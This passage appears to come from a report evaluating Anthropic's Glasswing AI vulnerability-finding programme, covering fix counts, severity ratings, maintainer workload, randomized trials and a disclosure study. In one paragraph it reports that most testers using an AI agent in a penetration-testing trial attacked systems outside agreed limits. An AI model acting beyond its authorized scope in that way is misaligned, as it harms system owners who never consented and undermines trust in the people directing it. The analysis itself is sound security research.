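### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

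The harshest audit so far, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports that only 217 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings have been marked as fixed, with just 15 more fixes since September, and calls this "a staggering failure". VulnCheck took the 217 figure from the ledger where Anthropic posts its commitment hashes.

In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026), who runs the German website KIberblick, compared this critique with Anthropic's dashboard and found that VulnCheck had copied the numbers correctly but had chosen the lower of two counts of repairs. The lower count, 217, covers findings with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while the higher count, 629, covers all the flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched.

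The difference probably comes mostly from delayed publication. Anthropic generally waits after a patch before it publishes the details, so the ledger can still list a repaired flaw as "disclosed". Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's audits, had noticed the mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. The dashboard's count then rose by 208 and the ledger's by only 15. VulnCheck's figure is still useful because outsiders can look up the findings it counts, while they have to take Anthropic's word for the other 412 patches.

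VulnCheck's own count also suggests that 217 is too low. It has found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a CVE when a fix is ready. Some of the 442 aren't on the dashboard, which lists 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub Security Advisories (notices that projects publish on the code-hosting site GitHub). One flaw can have both a CVE and an advisory, so adding the two figures could count some flaws twice.

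VulnCheck notes that its 442 CVEs are about 0.5% of the 93,450 published this year, but that percentage is a poor measure of Glasswing's contribution. The 93,450 cover all kinds of software, and the 442 leave out flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners found with the model and fixed in their own products without crediting Anthropic. The 442 also include the 28 Firefox flaws from before the launch, and in that respect they overstate Glasswing's contribution.

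#### Repeats and withdrawals

VulnCheck made a more serious mistake about duplicates. In Anthropic's glossary, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If others already knew about the flaw, Anthropic normally marks the entry as withdrawn instead. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, and VulnCheck took this as proof of its warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic withheld them.

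The repeats are a problem for a different reason, which is that maintainers may have spent time identifying them. Anthropic explains that its total of reports fell between October and November because it found that many reports it had already sent were duplicates of one another. Its count of unreviewed reports sent straight to maintainers fell from nearly 5,000 to 3,225. That drop is close to the number of newly found duplicates, which suggests that about a third of the unreviewed reports counted in October described a bug that Anthropic was also reporting elsewhere.

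Repeats also make the number of candidates a poor estimate of the number of flaws. Repeats account for 22.5% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. If they were equally common among all 37,966 candidates, about 29,400 distinct candidates would remain, including false alarms.

Some evidence supports VulnCheck's warning about delay. In September, Garrity found 18 published findings that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic has also withdrawn 419 entries, up from 245 in September. It withdraws entries for several reasons, though, so the total doesn't show how often someone else had patched the flaw first.

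#### Errors in retelling

Adding up the ledger's categories is a quick way to catch mistakes. The ledger had 217 fixed, 4,866 disclosed, 193 not yet disclosed, 1,654 duplicate and 419 withdrawn entries, for a total of 7,349. VulnCheck reports 1,654 duplicates in its text but 1,670 in its table, and only the first figure fits that total, so the table is wrong. VulnCheck also describes all 7,349 entries as "made public", though for most of them the public can see only a hash, dates, a status and some severity ratings.

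News reports introduced further errors. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, wrote that 4,866 was "almost 13%" of 5,276. It is 92% of 5,276 and 13% of all candidates. The article also described the 5,276 as validated vulnerabilities, but they are the entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals, and no outside firm had checked most of them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported that Anthropic had scanned 281 projects by May. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and 281 had received a report.

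#### What remains of the critique

VulnCheck is right that repair is slow and that Anthropic's records are hard to use. In September, Garrity counted 70 CVEs on one of Anthropic's lists and 82 on another. Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional large batches, so a finding's listed publication date could be earlier than the day readers could first see it.

A bigger concern is that many confirmed flaws haven't been reported to maintainers. Outside firms had judged 6,009 to be real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a review. The gap of 4,147 is up from 1,259 in May. Some of those flaws are repeats or were already known, and Anthropic may have reported others directly. But the company says "many" confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. The delay for those bugs is on Anthropic's side, though VulnCheck blames Glasswing in its headline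 for overwhelming maintainers.

### Three opinions on severity

A count of "serious" flaws depends on who rates them. For each of 1,868 findings in the ledger, Anthropic compares Claude's first rating with an outside firm's later rating.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
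| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating to 1,643 findings, or 88%. But a program that labelled everything "high" would have matched the firms 65% of the time, because they rated 65% of the findings high. Claude's "critical" ratings were much less reliable. The firms agreed with only 170 of the 302, although they lowered most of the others by one level. Across all findings, the firms lowered 169 of Claude's ratings and raised 56.

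In the November table, the firms agreed that 96% of the findings Claude rated high or critical were at least high. In May the figure was 62%, or 69% excluding false alarms. Claude may have improved, but the sample also changed. The May figure covers all the serious-looking candidates that people had assessed, while the November table includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Because Anthropic reports serious flaws first, many of those that firms downgraded to medium may be missing from the table because they are still waiting. An auditor would also want to know whether the firms saw Claude's rating before choosing their own.

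Maintainers seem to disagree with Claude far more. In a September post for VulnCheck, Garrity compared severity ratings for the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity didn't say how many entries the comparison covered. Cornelißen repeats the figures but describes them as coming from an analysis that VulnCheck cites, when VulnCheck calculated them itself.

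The percentages imply a minimum sample size, because each must come from a whole number of findings. The smallest sample that can produce both 91.5% and 51.3% after rounding is 117, with Claude rating 107 findings high or critical and maintainers rating 60 that way. In a sample of that size, chance could shift the maintainers' figure by about 9 percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain a gap of 40.

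The comparison may still not apply to Anthropic's other findings. A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, so the sample leaves out most flaws that maintainers haven't dealt with yet. Maintainers can also be wrong. They know how people use their software, which an outsider may misjudge, but they also have a reason to rate flaws low, because a lower rating means less urgent work and less embarrassment.

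Everyone could settle some of the disagreement by showing their reasoning. Security researchers often use CVSS, a standard scoring system based on factors such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage the attack could do. In June, Garrity complained that the ledger gave only the final ratings, without the assessments of each factor. With those assessments, a reader could tell whether Claude had misunderstood the flaw or had just assumed that the program was more exposed than it is.

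### Passing the checking to maintainers

Between May and November, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidate flaws a day, while outside firms reviewed about 27. At that rate, the firms would need more than three years to check the backlog, even if the models stopped searching. On 8 October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

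Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the models' findings to open-source projects without human review. Cornelißen (2026) describes the process in *OSS Scanner*. A maintainer applies and supplies build instructions. The models scan the code, other AI agents check the findings, and the project receives a bundle of reports by email. Each report explains the flaw and how to reproduce it, and some include a suggested patch. The maintainers are responsible for checking everything, and Anthropic limits its total liability to $1,000.

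This suits the maintainers who had been asking for raw reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Anthropic that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as those written by people and sometimes better. If a report comes with a working exploit, an engineer can confirm it almost immediately.

But the service is least suitable for the projects with the least time. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it for projects that already keep up with confirmed high- and critical-severity reports. Cornelißen points out that a library maintained by two people in their spare time will keep waiting for Anthropic to check its flaws, even if many other programs depend on it. Unreviewed reports also have no 90-day deadline, so a real flaw could sit unnoticed in a long list.

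#### What curl did with 45 reports

The maintainers of curl joined at the end of October. On 5 November they received 45 vulnerability reports. Anthropic's scanner had rated one medium severity and the rest low, and had also found 23 ordinary bugs. A few days later, VulnCheck reported that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports it had published so far, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and was still assessing nine. VulnCheck argued that this cast doubt on Anthropic's true positive rate.

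These figures were interim. Excluding the nine undecided reports, curl had rejected 19 of 25, or 76%. Stenberg later gave the verdicts on all 45 reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was wrong and proposed a patch that would have created the flaw it described. Since only five were vulnerabilities, at least one of the six early confirmations must have been reversed.

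The curl project judged that 89% of the reports did not describe vulnerabilities, but agreed that 91% described a real problem. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, an encryption library, reported a similar pattern in a statement that Anthropic published.

| | wolfSSL | curl |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 74 | 45 |
| Real problems, according to maintainers | 72 | 41 |
| Given a CVE (wolfSSL) or confirmed as vulnerabilities (curl) | 5 | 5 |

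Anthropic could truthfully use these figures to advertise success rates of 97% and 91%, while a critic could cite 7% and 11%. Some of wolfSSL's other valid reports may also describe vulnerabilities, since not every vulnerability gets a CVE. Stenberg said the curl reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He added that curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have classed more of the reported bugs as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

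The curl result is consistent with the 94.2% on the dashboard, because that rate comes mainly from findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-checked one, but its result suggests that many of the remaining 31,590 candidates, which are unreviewed and less serious, could be real bugs of little use to an attacker.

A count of confirmed reports can also undervalue a scanner. Anthropic's launch announcement quoted Stenberg saying the scanner had found "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". One flaw like that could matter more than all 45 reports in November.

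#### The time it takes

Stenberg spread the 45 reports over several days to avoid swamping the team. He complained that the reports were far too long. Some of the suggested patches were nearly perfect, but people usually had to write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote about them. Users had never run into most of these problems, so he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

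By November 2026, curl had already confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg (2026) describes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* how the project brought forward an October release because of one significant flaw and fixed 21 others at the same time. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, which lets volunteers help with them but also shows them to attackers before a fix exists.

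Other projects seem to be falling behind too. In May, maintainers had acknowledged 91% of Anthropic's reports. By November they had acknowledged 71%, and the number without a reply had grown from 145 to 1,452. Some of those unanswered reports were probably only days old, but Anthropic itself links the number of replies to the growing volume of reports that maintainers receive. The $35 million in credits that Anthropic offered in August can help people write and test patches, but they don't pay volunteers for the time they spend reading reports.

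### Tallies from other companies

Other developers also count flaws, but at different stages. In March 2026, OpenAI said that its scanner Codex Security had produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 30 days. These findings are closest to Anthropic's candidates, so comparing them with Anthropic's 629 patches would misleadingly make OpenAI look about 18 times as productive. Google counted at a much later stage when it announced CodeMender in October 2025, reporting that the tool had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. That number is harder to inflate, but readers would also need to know how many proposed fixes the maintainers rejected.

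The public CVE record is a more consistent measure for Microsoft and Google, which are among the 21 organizations that Epoch AI studied. But it combines flaws found by AI, by other tools and by people, and it omits flaws an organization has found but not yet disclosed. It can show that a company is publishing more vulnerabilities than before, but not that its AI model found them.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI bug-hunting project, KIberschutz, which checks each finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects. Maintainers have fixed about 96 of these (80%), compared with 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported (12.4%). Careful checking may explain the higher share, but a project that reports to only 15 sets of maintainers can also choose responsive ones and give each more help.

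## Measuring whether defenders did better

To learn how much safer a model made defenders, researchers have to compare defenders who have it with similar defenders who don't, because a count of fixes doesn't show this. In a randomized trial, they choose at random who gets the model, so any other differences between the groups, such as skill or budget, are due to chance. If the developer has already chosen who gets access, researchers can instead compare how much each group changed over the same period.

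Several teams have run randomized trials of AI help for security staff, but none tested Mythos Preview. The most detailed evidence on Glasswing comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares how much Anthropic's partners and other firms changed after the launch.

### Randomized trials of security staff

Microsoft ran early trials of Copilot for Security, its AI assistant for security teams. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes outside participants doing four tasks on a test system, such as summarizing an incident and analysing a script. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes a trial with 147 experienced professionals and calls the results "astounding". Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security* reports that experienced analysts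 with Copilot were 22% faster and 7% more accurate. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* reports that beginners were 26% faster and 44% more accurate. The models used in these trials are long out of date.

Beginners also gained the most in a later academic trial, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 48 participants analysed two programs without the source code and had AI help on one, chosen at random. With AI, novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98% and matched that of experts. The experts gained almost nothing, and the AI sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities. If newer models still help beginners most, a trial among the specialists at Anthropic's launch partners could understate what a small company would gain.

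Two trials in 2025 tested commercial products for routine defensive work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent from Microsoft, Bono's employer. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as phishing, which are attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money. Bono randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasoning, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had sorted them. Each analyst judged 25 emails.

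Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent caught 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure afterwards from the analysts' times and answers, assuming that analysts look only at the emails the agent has flagged, which no participant did, and that the agent makes no mistakes. Microsoft's internal measurements suggested a less accurate agent, one that catches about 80% of malicious emails and is correct about 80% of the time when it flags one. With that agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the figure drops to 3.1. The less accurate agent also produced no significant change in the share of malicious emails that analysts caught.

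People who rely on a good tool can become worse at catching what it misses. Bono tested how people handle the agent's errors by including malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI.

In a product announcement, Microsoft (2026) cited "independent" randomized studies in which analysts with the agent gave 77% more accurate verdicts. Bono, a Microsoft employee, had reported the same figure. It was calculated with a perfect agent, and drops to 48% with the less accurate one.

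The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, ran the other trial with support from Dropzone AI, whose product it tested. It randomly assigned 148 analysts to investigate two security alerts with or without the product. Those with AI finished 45% to 61% faster and were "22-29% more accurate". The alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports that 97% of analysts with AI reached the right conclusion on the first alert, compared with 68% of those without, and 85% did on the second, compared with 63%. The 22 and 29 are therefore percentage points, and the improvement is larger than they suggest, because wrong conclusions fell from 32% to 3% on the first alert and from 37% to 15% on the second. The alliance says that Dropzone had no influence on the content.

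A trial from November 2026 involved work closer to what Mythos Preview does. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, people who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All the testers had eight hours to attack the same simulated network. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, where several of the researchers work, funded the study.

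Testers with AI made 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. They also created more work for the experts checking their reports, who examined 411 possible findings from the AI group and rejected 105, compared with 139 examined and 27 rejected from the other group. Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI scanned or attacked systems outside the agreed limits, compared with 2 of the 20 without. On a real job, that could disrupt a system whose owner never agreed to a test.

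Yu and colleagues also ran the AI on its own. It made 22 findings, more than the average tester in either group, but never got into the internal network, while thirteen testers with AI and three without did. A defender who judged by the number of findings would have ranked the AI above most of the testers who got in.

Research on repair so far consists only of a plan and a small pilot. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) describe a partly EU-funded study in which they intend to have 60 freelance developers fix vulnerabilities with and without AI. Hidden tests will catch "fake fixes", patches that pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. In the pilot, eight doctoral students produced secure patches in 8 of 16 attempts with AI and 7 of 16 without, a difference far too small to show whether AI helped. One student got around the rules by running an AI model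 on their own computer, and Biolo and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee a control group free of AI.

A company deciding whether to pay for Mythos Preview needs to know what it adds to the AI tools the company already has. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with experience of penetration testing had used AI for it in the past year. All of these trials compare AI with no AI, so even a trial with a perfect AI-free control group would measure something slightly different from what the buyer needs to know. The trials also last only hours, and they measure speed, accuracy or findings rather than break-ins.

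### Comparing changes over time

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, so they are not a random sample. Comparing only the partners before and after April 2026 would credit the model with everything else that changed that year. Difference-in-differences is a standard method for avoiding this error. It subtracts the change among firms without access from the change among firms with access over the same period.

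For example, in Mosk's data, the average Glasswing firm published about 29 vulnerabilities a month before it got access and 116 a month afterwards, 3.96 times as many. Chinese firms, which couldn't use the model, together published 157 a month in the six months before the launch and 193 a month in the six months after it, 1.23 times as many. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms', access multiplied them by about 3.2 (3.96 divided by 1.23).

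The weak point of any such study is its assumption about what the Glasswing firms would have done without access, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before access began, and whether the method shows an effect in a period when there was none.

### Thirteen firms with the model and 267 without

The 13 Glasswing firms in the study are the launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May. The comparison group is the 267 Chinese firms with at least one published vulnerability since January 2024, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from all its models in September 2025, so none of these firms could join Glasswing at launch or later. Companies elsewhere might be among the roughly 150 organizations that Anthropic added in June without naming them.

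Mosk counted the vulnerabilities each firm published in each month from October 2025 to September 2026, which gives 280 firms × 12 months = 3,360 observations, and fitted this equation:

log(1 + N) = firm + month + β × access + error

N is the number of vulnerabilities the firm published that month. The "firm" term captures lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more software than a router company, and the "month" term captures anything that affected all firms that month. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it had the model and 0 otherwise, so β is the extra change among firms with access. Logarithms turn this into a comparison of growth rates. The equation uses N + 1 because many firms published nothing in some months, and zero has no logarithm.

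The estimate of β is 0.784, which means an increase of about 120% (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). For a firm that starts from 29 a month, this is about 36 more per month (30 × 1.19, where 30 is 29 plus the added 1). The 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 229%, so the direction is much clearer than the size.

This is well below the 3.2 in the simple example because the equation gives every firm equal weight. Microsoft and Google dominate the raw average, since each published around 600 vulnerabilities a month from June to September. The Linux Foundation's count hardly changed, and JPMorganChase published none before or after. When Mosk used a Poisson regression, which models the counts directly and gives large firms more weight, the increase was 211%. The 120% figure is a better guide to the increase at a typical partner, while the 211% figure is a better guide to the increase in the total number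 of disclosed flaws.

Adding 1 also shrinks the measured growth of firms with low counts. Doubling from 29 to 58 raises log(1 + N) by 0.68, but doubling from 0.5 to 1 raises it by only 0.29. Most of the Chinese firms publish less than one vulnerability a month, so a worldwide surge in bug-hunting would raise log(1 + N) more at the Glasswing firms and could look like an effect of access. The Poisson regression doesn't have this problem and gives a larger estimate, so the problem can't explain the result.

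| Comparison | β | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms, October 2025 to September 2026 | 0.784 | +119% |
| Same firms, Poisson regression | 1.136 | +211% |
| Same firms, data from January 2024, allowing Glasswing firms their own trend | 0.687 | +99% |
| Same firms, separating out access to Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, October 2025 to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
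| 267 Chinese firms, pretend launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% |

The last row is a placebo test. Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year early and ran the same comparison on data from October 2024 to September 2025. If the Glasswing firms had been pulling away from the Chinese ones all along, the pretend launch would have shown an effect too, but it showed almost none. The two groups also didn't diverge significantly in the months before the partners had the model, although the monthly estimates varied a lot.

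The treated group has only 13 firms, so one or two unusual ones could produce a large average. Leaving out any one firm still gives an estimate between 0.69 and 0.87. Mosk also calculated the uncertainty in twelve ways, several designed for small groups, and only one interval included zero.

The additional disclosures included serious flaws. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those whose potential damage is above the median, rose by about 150%. Disclosures roughly doubled both for flaws that an attacker could use over the internet without a password and for flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The second increase suggests that the search reached well beyond the memory errors that AI finds most easily. The firms weren't just clearing out old reports, either. Vendors reserve a CVE number when they accept a report or confirm a flaw, and the median time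 from then until publication fell from 75 days to 22.

### Why 120% becomes 40%

Because Chinese router makers are an odd comparison group for Apple and Microsoft, Mosk repeated the comparison with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks and security companies. Relative to these firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%. The confidence interval runs from a slight fall to a doubling, so it overlaps with the main result, but the threefold difference between the central estimates needs an explanation.

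Timing probably explains part of this. The comparison with the 26 firms stops in May because some of them may have got the model when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June. In the comparison with the Chinese firms, the monthly effect was also small at first, at 0.24 in the first month of access and 0.52 in the second, and later rose as high as 1.06. A study of only the first two months would have found a smaller effect whichever firms it used for comparison.

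The two groups of outsiders also had access to different models. Chinese firms couldn't use any Claude model, whereas a company like Adobe could buy Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's models. The 120% estimate therefore includes some of the benefit of having Claude at all. Mosk tried to remove this by allowing for a separate change from February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, and the estimate for Mythos Preview fell to 63%. That may remove too much, because Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and the adjustment attributes that month's rise to Opus. In the Poisson version, the estimate barely fell.

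The 40% figure could also be too low. At launch, Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organizations it didn't name. If any of the 26 firms were among them, part of the comparison group already had the model, which would shrink the gap between the groups.

The 40% figure uses the better comparison for judging defensive benefit, because most buyers would otherwise use another good AI model instead of Mythos Preview. But it covers only two months and is barely distinguishable from zero. The 120% figure covers six months and is clearly above zero, but it measures the gap between American firms with Anthropic's best model and Chinese firms with weaker AI tools.

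### Who found the additional flaws

If the model caused the rise, the firms' own security teams should have found many more flaws, and they did. The average Glasswing firm went from finding about 4 vulnerabilities a month internally to 32. Mosk calls this the most direct evidence that access produced new information inside the firms. This increase accounts for about a third of the total rise, or two fifths when counting flaws that a vendor's own advisory lists without crediting anyone.

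But reports from outsiders also tripled, from about 18 per firm per month to 54, and account for another two fifths of the rise. Relative to the Chinese firms, outside reports rose by 92%. Some of these outsiders may have had Mythos Preview, for instance staff at one partner who found a flaw in another's product. Independent researchers didn't have it, yet flaws credited to individuals with no listed employer also tripled. Evidently something besides the model was raising the numbers, such as better public AI tools or more interest in famous products, and it seems to have affected the Glasswing firms more than the Chinese ones. This is a good reason not to credit the model with the whole 120%.

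Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Many earn bug bounties, which companies pay for valid reports, so a company that finds its own flaws leaves them fewer to report for payment. Compared with researchers who had worked only on Chinese products, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch. They reported about 2.4 times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

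This suggests researchers moved to code the model hadn't reached, which would spread some of the benefit to companies without access. The change is small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw in Glasswing code every two years for each of the most affected researchers. Part of it may have begun before the launch, since these researchers' lead in Glasswing code was already shrinking in 2025. The rise in outside reports came mostly from people who had no credits in 2024.

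### Whether repair kept up

More discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write patches. Mosk checked this using 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to vendors. The programme, run by the security company Trend Micro, records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor ships a fix. The Glasswing firms' patch times did not rise relative to other vendors', and a relative slowdown of more than about 13% is unlikely. Linux distributions, which package fixes for their own users, also kept up, releasing them a median of one day after publication.

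Both measures leave out flaws that are still secret. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, most of them not yet disclosed. The main estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. A backlog of undisclosed flaws could therefore be growing inside these companies without affecting the repair times of disclosed ones. Mosk concludes that repair may become the bottleneck, and that the disclosure figures understate how many flaws the model found.

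### Attacks and dilution

The most important result for customers is how often attackers exploited the flaws. Mosk matched the published flaws with two lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one from VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the drop was in zero-day exploitation, in which attackers are already using a flaw when the firm discloses it. The chance of this fell by about 70%.

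The number of exploited flaws, however, didn't change detectably. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using, an effect known as dilution. Invented numbers show how it works:

| | Flaws disclosed | Exploited | Share exploited |
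|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 500 | 7 | 1.4% |
| With the model, dilution only | 1,500 | 7 | 0.5% |
| With the model, fewer attacks | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2% |

In the dilution case, the share falls by two thirds, but customers still face attacks on seven flaws. The last row is the only one in which anyone prevented attacks. A company could advertise the falling share in either case, so a buyer should always ask for the number of flaws attacked as well.

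The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited as zero-days is especially prone to dilution. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody detects an attack, and they would disclose it with or without an AI model. Flaws found by scanning code usually aren't linked to an attack, so adding a thousand of them to the list lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established", because 13 firms may be too few for the usual margins of error to be reliable. The result also depends on the comparison group and the time window. The fall is statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with the Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms. These windows contain few exploited flaws in Chinese products, with only eight in the three-month comparison, partly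 because researchers tend to detect attacks on those products months later.

The finding that the number of exploited flaws didn't change is weaker still. It comes from the comparison with the 26 large firms, so it covers only flaws disclosed by the end of May. The best estimate is that the number exploited within three months fell by about a third, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 68% to a rise of 38%. Mosk's statement that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks is true of the three-month count but not of the one-month count, which could have risen by as much as 164%.

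A real reduction might take longer to appear, since attackers had probably developed most of the zero-day attacks of mid-2026 before the launch. The additional flaws also looked dangerous. A widely used system for predicting exploitation rated them about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the number with public exploit code rose by roughly two thirds. Attackers seem not to have exploited them so far, perhaps because they can work on only a few flaws at a time.

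In the abstract, Mosk says that the model helped defenders "find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them". The firms did fix many flaws that no attacker was known to have used, so the claim is true of flaws, but it does not mean that attacks fell. The body of the paper is more careful, and describes the evidence as a basis for getting ahead of attackers rather than proof that defenders did so.

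### What the comparison cannot separate

Along with the model, Glasswing firms got free credits and sudden attention from their executives. Some of the rise may therefore come from more searching rather than a better model, as Epoch AI found with its own figures. Executives may also have told their security teams to publish faster. Because the "access" term in the equation is 1 for all of these changes together, it can't separate the model's effect from the rest.

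Chinese disclosure rules are less of a problem for this comparison than they first appear. Since 2021, vendors have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before there is a fix. Constant rules don't distort a comparison of changes, but stricter enforcement after April would have made the Glasswing firms look better. Mosk looked for signs of stricter enforcement and found the opposite. Flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and those published through independent organizations rose from 99 to 123. Chinese firms may still have found many more flaws with their own AI tools and fixed them quietly, which no public database would show.

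The study also doesn't measure whether customers installed the fixes, which they must do to benefit from them. Mosk could only see when vendors and Linux distributions released a fix, so the patch gap could have grown or shrunk without affecting the results.

A partner could separate most of these causes with a randomized trial. Microsoft, for example, could randomly choose half of its products to scan with Mythos Preview and spend the same amount scanning the rest with Claude Opus 4.6. Both halves would then have the same owner, budget, publicity and disclosure rules. Microsoft could also use its own update records to see how quickly customers installed the fixes.

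Such a trial would take about a year to measure the effect on attacks, even if all 13 firms took part. To have a good chance of detecting a halving in exploited flaws, it would need about 40 of them in the half without Mythos Preview, and the two halves together would have 6.5 a month.

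## Weighing the gain against help to attackers

Fixing a flaw protects people only if attackers would otherwise have used it. The fix can also expose anyone who hasn't installed it, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. Whether fixing the flaw helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how likely attackers were to find it on their own.

### When publishing a fix is worth it

Rescorla set out this trade-off in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). He imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers break into computers whose owners are slow to install it, at a cost of C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else ever finds the flaw, and it does no harm. But if an attacker finds it, secret attacks follow, at a cost of C_priv, until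 someone notices. The vendor then publishes a fix, and the public attacks happen anyway.

If p is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected harm only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose attackers would break into 25 companies in secret and 100 more after the fix comes out. Reporting the flaw leads to 100 break-ins for certain, while keeping quiet leads to 125 with probability p. Reporting is therefore better only if p is above 100/125, or 80%. Other invented figures give very different thresholds:

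| Situation | Secret break-ins | Break-ins after the fix | Reporting helps if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 25 | 100 | 80% |
| Attackers would use the flaw in secret for years | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Nearly all users update automatically | 25 | 10 | 29% |
| Attackers turn fixes into exploits faster | 25 | 200 | 89% |

The same report could harm the users of a product that people update slowly and protect the users of one that updates itself.

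AI makes the case in the last row more likely. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI and software flaws for the US standards agency NIST and two universities. They note that Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public fixes within hours. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

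Rescorla deliberately favoured reporting by assuming that anyone who rediscovered a flaw would be an attacker. But the person who rediscovers it may be another well-meaning researcher, and then the first report only leads to an earlier fix. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, therefore ties the value of a report to the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning researcher reported it.

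### Whether the flaws run out

Rescorla estimated p from the rate at which people were finding flaws. If a program has a limited number of flaws, each repair leaves fewer to find, so discoveries should slow down. If they never slow down, the supply is practically endless, and an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw a researcher has just found.

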